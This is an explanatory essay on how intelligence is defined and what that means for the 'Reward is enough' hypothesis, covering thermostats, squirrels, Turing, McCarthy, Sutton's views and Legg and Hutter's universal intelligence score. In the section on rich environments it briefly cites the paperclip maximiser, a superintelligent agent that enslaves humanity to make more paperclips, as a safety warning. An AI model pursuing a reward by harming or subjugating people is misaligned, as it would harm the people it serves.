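# Defining intelligence by behaviour or by what is inside, and what each choice means for the claim that reward is enough

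## Three ways to define intelligence

Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and philosophy have no agreed definition of intelligence. Most proposed definitions fall into three groups. Behavioural definitions depend only on what a system does. Mechanism-based definitions also consider how the system does it, and consciousness-based definitions require subjective experience. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Whether an experiment is relevant to this hypothesis can depend on the definition used.

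### Agents, histories and policies

The working vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and everything else is its environment. Silver and colleagues draw that line tightly: the agent is only the part that makes decisions, so a robot's cameras and arms belong to its environment. At each time step t the agent receives an observation O_t and chooses an action A_t. The history is the whole sequence up to the present moment:

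H_t = O_1, A_1, O_2, A_2, …, O_t

A policy is the function from histories to actions, A_t = π(H_t). (For an agent that sometimes chooses at random, the policy gives a probability for each action.)

A thermostat is about the simplest agent there is. Suppose it reads the temperature once a minute, in whole degrees, and has two possible actions.

| Temperature reading | Action |
|---|---|
| 18°C or below | heating on |
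| 19°C | heating on |
| 20°C | heating off |
| 21°C or above | heating off |

Those four rows are its entire policy, and its action depends only on the latest reading. But a thermostat like this would keep switching the heating on and off as the room drifted between 19 and 20 degrees. A better one leaves the heating as it is between 18 and 21 degrees, so its action at 20 degrees depends on whether the heating was on a minute earlier. Its table therefore needs rows for histories, not just temperatures.

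Reward is a number the agent receives at each step, measuring progress towards a goal. For the heating, it might be 1 for each minute the room is between 19 and 21 degrees and 0 otherwise, so a perfect day would total 1,440. The thermostat in the table never uses that number, because an engineer filled in its rows. A learning agent would adjust its own rows to increase the total and could end up with exactly the same table, so you can't tell from a policy alone how it was produced.

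### One policy, many programs

A policy also doesn't specify how the agent carries it out. A chip could store the four rows and look up the right one, or it could compare the reading with 19.5. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, distinguishes the "agent function", which is the abstract mapping from everything the agent has perceived to an action (the policy), from the "agent program", which runs inside a physical system and implements that mapping. Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. Its program takes one line: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other square. A table for the same policy would be infinitely long unless the agent's lifetime were limited.

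A cleaner example is a pair of programs that add the whole numbers from 1 to n. The first adds them one at a time, and the second uses the formula n(n+1)/2. For n = 100, the formula works because the numbers form fifty pairs (1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on) that each add up to 101. Both programs give the same answer for every n. For n = 1,000,000, the first performs about a million additions and the second only three operations, but a person who sees only the questions and answers cannot tell which program is which.

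A person with a stopwatch might tell the slow adder from the fast one. Whether speed is part of behaviour is debatable, but Silver and colleagues count it. In their example, a lion attacks an agent that is still computing whether to run. On their view, the two adders have different policies, and the fast one would need a built-in delay to match the slow one.

Under a behavioural definition, two systems with the same policy are equally intelligent, whatever goes on inside them. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, sets out the opposing view, which Block calls "psychologism". On this view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the internal information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave the same way on every possible input, and one could still be intelligent while the other is not.

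Mechanism-based definitions of intelligence differ in how closely the insides of two systems have to match, so anyone who holds one needs to say how detailed a description of the mechanism counts. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) starts from an old distinction in cognitive science. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same outputs from the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent, in the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's sense, if they also use the same algorithm built from the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues think Pylyshyn's standard is too strict for comparing brains with computers. They propose an intermediate standard that requires a match on seven features of the problem-solving process, including revising after failure, returning to the same material over time, and judging which problems are worth the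 work. Some of these features are visible from outside, but Richardson and colleagues still distinguish carrying out a process from displaying one, because a language model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced its answer.

Philosophers describe part of this dispute with the older terms "behaviourism" and "functionalism". Philosophical behaviourism is a thesis about meaning, as Block and Fodor noted in 1972. It holds that to call someone thirsty is to say that she is disposed to drink when water is available. Functionalists hold that "thirst" names an internal state defined by its causes and effects. Lack of water causes thirst, which, together with the belief that a glass holds water, makes her reach for the glass. Neither view ties the mind to a particular material, which is one reason people confuse them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for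 assessing consciousness in AI, describes the behavioural level as "shallow functional", since many deeper arrangements could produce the same behaviour. In the step-by-step adding program, the running total has a causal role, because the previous total and the next number produce it and it then produces the next total. The formula program has no state with that role. Functionalists can therefore distinguish two programs that behaviourists must treat as the same, so functionalist accounts of intelligence belong with the mechanism-based definitions.

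Consciousness-based definitions also require a system to have experiences. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in a 1949 lecture, which Konigsberg quotes at length in *Beyond Behavior* (2026), that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Some writers group consciousness with mechanism. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), for example, describes a single "process-centric" vision that includes both human-like processing and sentience, though it objects that nobody can measure sentience directly and builds its own framework without it. The two are better kept apart, because an engineer can open the step-by-step program and read off the running total, but she has no agreed way to detect an experience. Other writers leave consciousness out, as in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), which treats intelligence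 as whatever gets tasks done correctly and consciousness as a separate question.

### Turing's game and McCarthy's definition

Two older proposals stand behind most of this literature, and both are harder to classify than their reputations suggest.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaces it with a game, because Turing thought that answering it by the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The interrogator has to work out which of them is the woman, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with about a billion bits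 of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of giving the right answer after five minutes of questions.

The conversation is typed so that looks and voice don't affect the result, and questions can be on any topic. In one sample exchange, the witness is asked to add 34,957 to 70,764, pauses for about thirty seconds, and answers 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721, and a mistake like this could help a machine pass for a person.

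Reading Turing's test as a definition of intelligence goes beyond what he wrote. Block reads it that way in his later essay *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, calling it an influential behaviourist definition. Konigsberg reads it as a decision about evidence, by which only behaviour would count and questions about process would be set aside. Turing wrote that he would replace the question of whether machines can think "instead of attempting such a definition". He also granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Such a machine could think and still lose the game, so the test does not define thinking, though Turing did claim that playing well is enough.

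The American computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The phrase "ability to achieve goals in the world" sounds behavioural. In an interview (Computer History Museum, *Oral History of John McCarthy*, 2012), he tied intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether by a human, a Martian or a mechanism. "Computational part" excludes muscle and money, which also help people reach their goals.

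But McCarthy also wrote that intelligence "involves mechanisms", and that researchers could not yet say in general which computational procedures deserve the name. This mattered to him even in chess, where he observed that programs had reached grandmaster level with fewer intellectual mechanisms than a human player has, "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". That complaint makes no sense on a behavioural definition, at least within chess, because a program that plays the same moves counts as the same player. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) raise a related problem with the definition in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. If a goal is just a ranking of policies, then it already specifies what to do, and the "computational part" is reduced to carrying out instructions. They object that intelligence surely involves more computation than that.

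The word "goals" also needs defining. Richard Sutton, a co-author of *Reward is enough*, borrowed a definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. As Matuschak summarises it in *Rich Sutton*, a system has a goal when treating it as having one is a useful way to understand its behaviour. Whether a system has a goal therefore depends partly on the observer. Under this definition, the thermostat only just counts as trying to keep the room warm, and we can decide that without looking inside it.

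### Definition, evidence and evaluable claims

Chemists define gold by the 79 protons in its nucleus, but jewellers can identify it by testing it with acid. Arguments about intelligence often confuse what a thing is with how we find out about it. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) separates the two explicitly, then argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a system to be intelligent. A person can also define intelligence by mechanism and still rely on behaviour as evidence, as McCarthy did. In his note *Defining intelligence* (1983), he wrote that an intelligent entity may demonstrate its understanding by successful action, but that the understanding "isn't identical with it". He was not embarrassed to lack an operational definition (one that equates a thing with the result of a test), because physicists have none for the charmed quark.

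In the history of psychology, "behaviourism" has referred to both a rule about method and a view about meaning. According to Konigsberg, most academic psychologists from about 1913 until the late 1950s accepted only observable behaviour as scientific evidence. A psychologist could follow this rule about method and still believe that people have rich inner lives, in which case she would not be a behaviourist about meaning.

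The dispute over a model called Centaur shows how behaviour can be evidence about mechanism. Centaur is a language model further trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted people's choices on new tasks better than models designed for those tasks, but Richardson and colleagues deny that it reaches those choices as people do. They argue partly from tests of its behaviour, without looking inside the model. Centaur often still matches the human choices when experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading, so it probably does not use what the instructions mean. This finding should also matter to someone who defines intelligence by behaviour, because Centaur's policy differs from people's if, as is presumably the case, people change their choices when their instructions change.

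Inspecting an agent's insides can also provide evidence about its behaviour. A test covers only a few of the possible histories that a policy covers. The vacuum cleaner can perceive four things (either square, clean or dirty), so over a life of 1,000 steps its table would have more than 10^602 rows. No one could test every row, but anyone can work out what the vacuum cleaner would do in each case by reading its one-line program. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) holds that an outsider can perceive an agent's intelligence only through its behaviour. That is roughly true of a stranger in conversation but plainly false of a program with readable code. Large neural networks lie somewhere in between.

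A claim is evaluable when some possible observation would count for or against it, even if that observation would not be decisive or nobody has the instruments for it yet. "There are bacteria under the ice of Europa" is evaluable although no one has drilled there. "Every agent acts according to its policy" is not evaluable, because the policy is by definition whatever the agent does. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat found the same fault in the hypothesis of Silver and colleagues, because if intelligence just is the ability to maximise reward, no experiment could show that maximising reward fails to produce it.

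Whether a claim can be tested may depend on how its terms are defined. Suppose an engineer uses reward to train a heating controller and claims that it has learned to plan ahead. If planning means acting in ways that suit later conditions, she can check whether the heating comes on before a cold night and stays off before a mild one. If planning means forming a forecast and using it to choose an action, the early start is only weak evidence, because the controller may have learned to respond to some cue that happens to come before cold nights. She would have to find the forecast inside the controller, and perhaps alter it to see whether the action changed. If planning requires the experience of looking ahead, she needs an agreed link between that experience and something she can observe. Without that link, neither the switching times nor the forecast would be evidence for or against her claim.

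## The 2021 paper "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and three colleagues at the AI company DeepMind challenged their field's habit of giving each ability its own goal. Researchers trained vision programs to label objects and language programs to predict words. This worked well for many separate abilities, but combining them in one agent remained an open problem. Silver and his colleagues proposed reward as the single goal. They argued that an agent pursuing reward in a complicated enough world would acquire the separate abilities because it needs them.

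### The argument from rich environments

The natural world is so complex that an animal needs a range of sophisticated abilities to succeed in it, and reward measures success. Silver and colleagues therefore argue that any behaviour that maximises reward in such a world "must necessarily exhibit those abilities".

The paper's main example is a squirrel whose reward is satiation (negative hunger). To keep its hunger down, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and bluff so that rivals don't steal them. These tasks require perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence, although none of these abilities is specified in the reward.

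Suppose, for illustration, that the squirrel buries 300 nuts in autumn and needs three a day through a winter of 100 days. Rivals steal half the nuts unless it misleads them, and without memory it finds only a third of what is left. A squirrel that can neither remember nor mislead recovers 50 nuts, enough for about 17 days. Memory alone raises that to 150 nuts, enough for 50 days. The squirrel needs both abilities to recover all 300 and have enough food for the whole winter.

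But this holds only if the squirrel has no other way to find the nuts. A squirrel that could smell them through the soil would not need to remember where they were. A biologist could tell which method a squirrel uses by moving the nuts overnight, since a squirrel relying on memory would dig in the old places. Silver and colleagues hedge here too, writing that the squirrel must "presumably" have these abilities.

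The word "maximises" causes another difficulty, because real agents fall short of the maximum. If bluffing saved only 2 per cent of the nuts, a squirrel could do very well without it. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton describes the "big world hypothesis", that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no agent can behave optimally. If this is right, the argument supports a weaker conclusion, that successful agents will have the abilities on which most of their reward depends.

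Silver and colleagues claim that the abilities associated with intelligence will arise under many ordinary rewards that nobody chose for the purpose. For example, a squirrel that maximised its survival time or its number of offspring would need much the same skills as one that minimised hunger. This is much stronger than the trivial version of the claim, which they also acknowledge. In that version, an engineer can in principle encode any behaviour by choosing a reward for it, such as a point for every correctly labelled photograph.

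The paper's extreme case is an agent that receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. The agent has to recognise pebbles and pick them up, and it may also need to travel to other beaches and understand how tides move pebbles. To collect more, it might use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or build a corporation.

How much of this the agent needs depends on the period over which its reward is added up. Suppose it can gather 1,000 pebbles a day by hand, or spend 50 days building a machine that then quarries 10,000 a day. Over 100 days, hand-gathering brings in 100,000 pebbles and the machine 500,000, but the machine comes out ahead only if the count runs for at least 56 days. Silver and colleagues leave the choice of period open, allowing a sum over a fixed number of steps, a discounted sum (in which later rewards count for less) or an average per step.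 They suggest that the emergence of intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward signal. It looks less robust to the choice of period, since an agent whose reward is counted over a short period, on a beach with plenty of pebbles, needs to do little more than gather them.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. They mean the comparison as a warning about safety, but they also concede much of the argument by making it, because an agent could hardly enslave humanity without most of the abilities in question.

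### The hypothesis and the conjecture

Silver and colleagues make two claims that readers often treat as one. Their hypothesis is that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", meaning that they are a means to maximising it. Later in the paper, they offer a conjecture about how to build an intelligent agent, which is that powerful reinforcement learning agents placed in complex environments will in practice become intelligent by trial and error.

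Sutton made the same distinction in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson. Hanson complained that the paper included little about how an agent builds internal models. Sutton answered that it couldn't include more, because reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". He borrowed from the vision scientist David Marr, who described systems at three levels: what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical hardware. The hypothesis belongs to the first level.

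The hypothesis and the conjecture could each be true without the other. If every intelligent ability serves some reward, but trial and error would take a billion years to find the right behaviour, the hypothesis would be true but the conjecture useless. Conversely, trial-and-error learners might become intelligent even if some of what people count as human intelligence serves no reward. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how fast their agents would learn, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails.

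### An agent of any kind

The formal set-up consists of an agent and an environment that take turns:

A_t = α(H_t)

O_{t+1} = ε(H_t, A_t, η_t)

The agent α chooses an action from the history so far. The environment ε returns the next observation, which depends on the history, the action and possibly some randomness η_t. The reward R_t is one number within that observation. So α is the policy, π, under another letter, except that Silver and colleagues restrict it to what a limited memory or a limited number of neurons could carry out. (The restriction matters if someone proposes to store every response in advance.)

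"Reward is enough" calls its hypothesis "agnostic to the nature of the agent". Under its equations, two agents with the same α but different insides earn the same total reward if they are in the same environment and chance events turn out the same for both. They receive the same first observation, so they choose the same first action. The environment then gives both the same second observation, and so on. Their histories therefore match at every step, including the rewards.

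Silver and colleagues mostly write of an ability as something that behaviour exhibits. If so, the two agents also have the same abilities, and an observer who knew everything an agent would do could settle whether its abilities served its reward without examining its internals. On this reading, the hypothesis fits a behavioural definition of intelligence.

The environment equation has no term for the energy that the agent's own computation uses, although it does allow for the time that computation takes. Brains run on sugar, so a squirrel with an inefficient brain would get hungry sooner than one with an efficient brain, even if both behaved in exactly the same way.

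### Knowledge and internal state

Silver and colleagues define at least one ability, knowledge, by mechanism rather than by behaviour. They describe it as "information that is internal to the agent", such as the parameters of the functions the agent uses to choose actions or to predict rewards and observations.

"Reward is enough" argues that an environment can require learning, and the argument depends on a limit to how much knowledge an agent can hold. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had time to learn anything, so some of its knowledge must be innate. But an early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might have had to deal with polar bears or lions, build with ice or mud, or live through locusts or war. Nobody could hold the knowledge needed for every possible life. If the total exceeds what an agent can hold, the agent has to learn the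 part that its own life requires.

An observer can test this part of the claim from outside to some extent. If a squirrel digs in January where it buried a nut in October, and nothing it can see or smell marks the spot, it must carry information about the location in some form. A researcher would have to look inside the squirrel to find out what form that information takes and whether the squirrel could use it for anything else.

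The idea that people use language to gain reward goes back to the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner. In the paper's one sentence on behaviourism, Silver and colleagues say that reinforcement learning differs from it in "allowing an agent to construct and use internal state". Their wording allows internal state but does not require it, and the hypothesis does not imply that an agent without internal state would be less intelligent if it could somehow behave in the same way.

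Sutton was more emphatic in his AIhub interview with Hanson. "We are not behaviourists," he said, explaining that his field studies the algorithms at work inside the mind. He also said that an agent needs a model of its world to get reward. This claim about mechanism goes further than the paper, which lists "model-free" learning (learning which actions bring reward without learning to predict what the world will do) among the methods for maximising reward. An agent that did well in a rich environment with no model inside it would be a counterexample to Sutton's claim, but it would not affect the hypothesis as published.

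### Sutton on goals

The paper also uses the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose engineers set its reward as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Nobody set the squirrel's reward, and Silver and colleagues say only that its behaviour "may be understood" as maximising something such as satiation. The squirrel's case, unlike AlphaZero's, therefore depends on what makes such a description correct.

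Sutton had an answer by 2016, though he started from a different concern. In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, Sutton (2001) complained that his colleagues admired any system that worked, when "it matters how the system was made". He argued that a system people tune by hand can't become more complex than a few programmers can keep in their heads.

In a July 2016 note, *The Definition of Intelligence*, Sutton combined McCarthy's definition with Dennett's idea that having a goal depends partly on the observer. On his account, a system has a goal for an observer who gets further by thinking about what it achieves than about how it works. The owner of a house does best to think of the thermostat as keeping the rooms warm. A repairman needs to know about its parts, so for him it has no goal. In another of Sutton's examples, a weak player can best predict a chess program by assuming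 that it wants to checkmate him, but its programmer, who knows that it doesn't look many moves ahead, may do better by thinking about the code. Sutton repeated this account in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), a year before *Reward is enough* appeared.

This makes it easy to say that a squirrel maximises satiation, because the description only has to be useful, and nobody has to find a satiation counter in the squirrel's brain. But it also makes intelligence depend on the observer. The weak player and the programmer face the same program with the same policy, yet under the 2016 definition it counts as achieving goals for only one of them. Under a strictly behavioural definition, the result would be the same for both.

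The definition can still be tested once someone names the observer. The weak player could predict the program's next hundred moves, first by asking what would help it win and then from whatever he knows of its code, and count the correct predictions from each method. The result depends partly on what he knows. If he studied the code for a month, he might predict the moves better from the code, and under this definition the program would then no longer have a goal.

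By 2025 Sutton sounded stricter about this. He told Patel in the podcast interview *Richard Sutton* that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence" and that without one "you're just a behaving system". When Patel suggested that language models have the goal of predicting the next word, Sutton said this didn't count as a goal, because predicting the words that arrive does not influence them. He accepted that a system working on mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof.

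This is hard to reconcile with the 2016 note, in which a thermostat had a goal if its owner found it useful to say so. The two may be consistent if a goal has to be an outcome in the world that the system's actions can affect, since the thermostat would then have a goal and the pure predictor would not. That would be a behavioural criterion, and a better one than usefulness to an observer, but Sutton did not state it explicitly.

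### One number for several aims

Vamplew and colleagues agree that reward can account for knowledge, learning and imitation, but they reject the assumption that reward comes as a single number, or scalar. Animals have to balance food, water, pain, company and much else, and Vamplew and colleagues think an intelligent agent needs a separate reward for each aim.

Part of their case is mathematical. Suppose a squirrel can follow one of three policies, which bring it different amounts of food and safety.

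| Policy | Food | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 0 |
| Timid | 0 | 10 |
| Careful | 4 | 4 |

A single reward can combine the two columns by giving food a weight w between 0 and 1 and safety a weight of 1 − w. The bold policy then scores 10w, the timid one 10(1 − w), and the careful one always 4. For any w, at least one of the bold and timid policies scores 5 or more, so the careful policy never scores highest, although it is the only one of the three that leaves the squirrel both fed and safe.

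This objection is sound for weighted sums, but a single number can combine the two totals in other ways. An engineer could set the squirrel's reward at the end of the season to the smaller of its two totals. The careful policy would then win by 4 to 0. Silver and colleagues give weighted combinations as only one example of what a scalar can represent, alongside attitudes to risk.

Strict priorities are harder to reduce to a single number. An agent might put safety first and let food decide only between equally safe options. If safety and food can each take any value on a continuous scale, no single score reproduces that ordering. If both come in whole-number levels and food runs from 0 to 99, the score 100 × safety + food does reproduce it, but only when outcomes are certain. When they are uncertain, an agent maximising the average score would accept a 1-in-200 risk of losing a level of safety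 for one extra unit of food, which an agent with strict priorities would never do. Real animals may not have priorities that strict, since squirrels, for example, cross roads despite the danger.

Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to the brain. Some regions may represent the value of different things in a "common currency", but those values change, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal. This seems a weak objection to the squirrel example, because a reward for satiation already makes food worth more to a hungry squirrel.

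Hanson had put a similar point to Sutton a couple of months earlier. Sutton replied, in the AIhub interview, that people do trade a good home life against a good working life, so the two must be comparable. He called the single number his "null hypothesis" and said he would keep it as long as he could. But people could settle such conflicts case by case without any common scale. One sign of that would be circular choices, such as preferring the job to the family, the family to the holiday, and the holiday to the job.

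Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent with one overall reward might develop several internal ones, much as evolution, which they treat as optimising reproductive fitness alone, produced animals with many drives. They think designing the separate rewards directly is more practical and makes the result easier for people to check and correct. That may well be good engineering advice, but it is compatible with a version of the hypothesis that its authors could accept.

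### Restatements since 2021

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI trained on human data is approaching a limit and that agents should learn mainly from their own interaction with the world. In a footnote, they restate the 2021 hypothesis that intelligence and its abilities could "be understood as subserving" the maximisation of reward, writing instead that these "can emerge naturally from" it. This changes the hypothesis from a way of understanding intelligence wherever it is found to a description of a process that produces it, which is much closer to the conjecture.

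The same footnote extends the claim to environments that contain people and to rewards based on human feedback. Silver and Sutton prefer what they call grounded rewards, which measure consequences in the world, such as exam results for a language tutor or heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. They also suggest that a neural network could take what the user wants as input and combine such signals to fit it. The network's output would still be a scalar, even though it would reflect more aims.

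Both men have since put more weight on where an ability comes from. Silver told an audience in Heidelberg, as Physics World (2025) reported, that giving AI the knowledge humans already have doesn't answer "the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn for itself. Sutton, who has now co-founded a company called Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning, told Sequoia Capital that today's language models don't learn from experience because "their weights never change". (The weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts.)

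That remark is about mechanism, and it doesn't fit the 2021 equations. In A_t = α(H_t), an agent learns if earlier events in its history improve its later actions, and it could do this by changing its weights or by keeping notes. Silver and Sutton write that adaptation "may happen by any means", including adapting to feedback within a conversation while the weights stay fixed. Under the 2021 definition, Sutton would have to show that systems with fixed weights improve less over a long life. He may be able to, but he would need more evidence than the fact that their weights are fixed.

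### What would count against each claim

Herbert Roitblat complained in TechTalks that the paper offers consistency in place of evidence. For each ability, the paper describes only how reward could have produced it. A story Hanson told Sutton in the AIhub interview shows why this is a problem. In the 1970s, experimenters trained animals to press a lever several times for each piece of food, then put a bowl of free food at the back of the cage. The animals ignored the bowl and kept pressing. When the experimenters locked the lever, the animals ate a little from the bowl and went straight back to check whether it was still locked.

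An animal that maximised food for the least effort would not do this. Sutton responded that we don't know what our rewards are, and that they probably include some value placed on understanding the world. That is plausible for a caged rat with little else to do. But if researchers may revise the reward after seeing the behaviour, no behaviour can count against the hypothesis.

They can avoid this by fixing the reward first, which is easy with artificial agents because an engineer writes it down. Suppose she trains simulated squirrels in two forests with the same reward for food, and only one forest has thieves. The hypothesis predicts that bluffing will appear in the forest with thieves, where it saves nuts. If it does, and the squirrels end up with less food when she prevents them from bluffing, that is evidence for the hypothesis. It would be evidence against the hypothesis if a sophisticated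 ability kept appearing, under many different rewards, in agents that collected just as much reward without it. It would also be evidence against the hypothesis if some crude trick earned as much reward as any behaviour could in a plainly rich environment. Under a behavioural definition of intelligence, she can make all these observations without looking inside the agents.

The conjecture needs a different test, because it concerns what learners achieve in practice. One failure would prove little, since defenders could reply that the learner was not powerful enough or the environment not complex enough. A researcher would have to specify in advance how powerful the learner and how complex the environment should be, and which abilities she expected to see. If she then trained larger and larger learners, and their reward kept rising while they acquired none of those abilities, the result would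 count against the conjecture. The 2025 wording, that intelligence "can" emerge from maximising reward, is safer because a single success would prove it and no number of failures could refute it.

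## Legg and Hutter's score, and claims true by definition

Testing the reward claim from behaviour alone requires deciding which behaviour counts as intelligent, and how much. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most developed answer. It condenses psychologists' definitions into a single idea, that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments. Legg and Hutter treat reasoning, planning and similar capacities as causes of intelligence, so an agent with quite different capacities from ours could be just as intelligent. They turn this definition into a formula that gives every agent a single score. Because the formula measures success by reward, it can make the reward claim true by definition.

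### The formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent's policy and Υ (capital upsilon) is its score. Each μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the average total reward the policy receives in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a complexity of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8 and one with 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. The score is the sum (Σ) of every V multiplied by its weight.

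Total reward is limited because, as with the pebble collector, which of two agents does better can depend on how long rewards are counted. Legg and Hutter did not want to choose a period, or a rate at which later rewards lose value, so they built this into each environment, whose rewards must be spread over time so that they never total more than 1.

Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. When an intelligence test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the accepted next number is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter consider the preference for 10 part of intelligence, and under their weights, agents that prefer simpler explanations score higher on average.

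In another of their examples, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes, but this time the stranger shoots him. A player too dim to notice the pattern might say no and survive. He does well in this environment by luck, but he earns less in all the simpler ones that begin the same way and involve no shooting, so his score is low.

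The formula also favours breadth. IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learner that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation and tries a random action one time in ten. The low score seems fair, because if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a strong player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rewrote it.

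Nobody can calculate a real agent's score, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) explains that the score is only "asymptotically computable", so any practical test has to approximate it.

### Speed and consciousness

The score depends only on the policy. The agent and the environment take turns, so an agent could spend a second or a century on each move. The slow and fast programs that add the numbers from 1 to n would therefore score the same, although Silver and colleagues would count the delay against the slow one. Legg and Hutter defend leaving out efficiency with the example of a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person because its brain is smaller. (François Chollet's alternative measure, by contrast, defines intelligence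 as efficiency in acquiring new skills.)

Legg and Hutter respond to the complaint that they ignore consciousness by saying that they want to build powerful and flexible machines. For that purpose, consciousness matters only if it measurably affects how well an agent performs in some well-defined environment. Their score already includes any such effect, because it covers all such environments. If consciousness has no such effect, it is irrelevant to their aim, though they add that this is "not the same as saying that these things do not exist".

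This is a good answer for an engineer. It won't persuade someone who thinks that intelligence requires experience, because it explains what Legg and Hutter need the word for, but not why others should use it the same way. Legg and Hutter describe one result that would connect the two views. If mathematicians proved that no feasible machine could score above some limit, and people scored above it, that would prove that something in people is beyond computation. Legg and Hutter suggest that it might be consciousness.

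### Two agents in three environments

The real sum has infinitely many terms, but three are enough to show how it works.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Υ(A) = 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.256

Υ(B) = 0.5/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.253

Agent A scores slightly higher than B, although B does much better in two of the three environments. A leads because it does better in environment 1, which has more weight than the other two combined.

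But the complexities depend on the computer, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A game that takes one command in one language may take a page in another. Legg and Hutter therefore measure K on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose that on a different reference machine, environment 1 takes 3 bits and environment 2 takes 2 bits. Each agent earns the same reward in each environment as before, but B now leads by 0.291 to 0.169.

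The choice of machine can matter for Legg and Hutter's score, though it hardly matters for many other purposes. Any such machine can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so changing machines lengthens the shortest description of something by at most the translator's length. Ten extra bits are negligible in a description of a million bits, but in the score they can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, and the environments with the shortest descriptions have the most weight. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing machines could reorder agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines were simple.

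### Rigged machines

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. At each step AIXI considers every environment that fits its history, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It gets the top score if it uses the same reference machine as the score, but with a different machine it can score almost as badly as any agent could. For any policy that a computer can carry out, including "do nothing", we can choose a reference machine that brings its score as close to the maximum as we like.

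For example, suppose we add a fourth environment to the table, and some machine can describe it in one bit, so its weight is 1/2. It gives a reward of 1 to any agent whose first action is to wait, and nothing to any other. An agent that always waits now scores at least 0.5. If A and B both begin by doing something else, they score lower, staying at 0.256 and 0.253.

Leike and Hutter use a subtler trap against AIXI. Their environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from it. If the choice of machine gives this environment enough weight, AIXI never departs from the policy, so it never learns whether doing so would really end its rewards. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it could keep following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a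 coin.

Even a mildly strange machine can have this effect. A rigged machine that needs only about 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs can hold AIXI to a policy whenever that policy's expected reward is above 0.001. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory test for a natural one. We could require short translators to and from a machine we trust, but we would still have to choose that machine.

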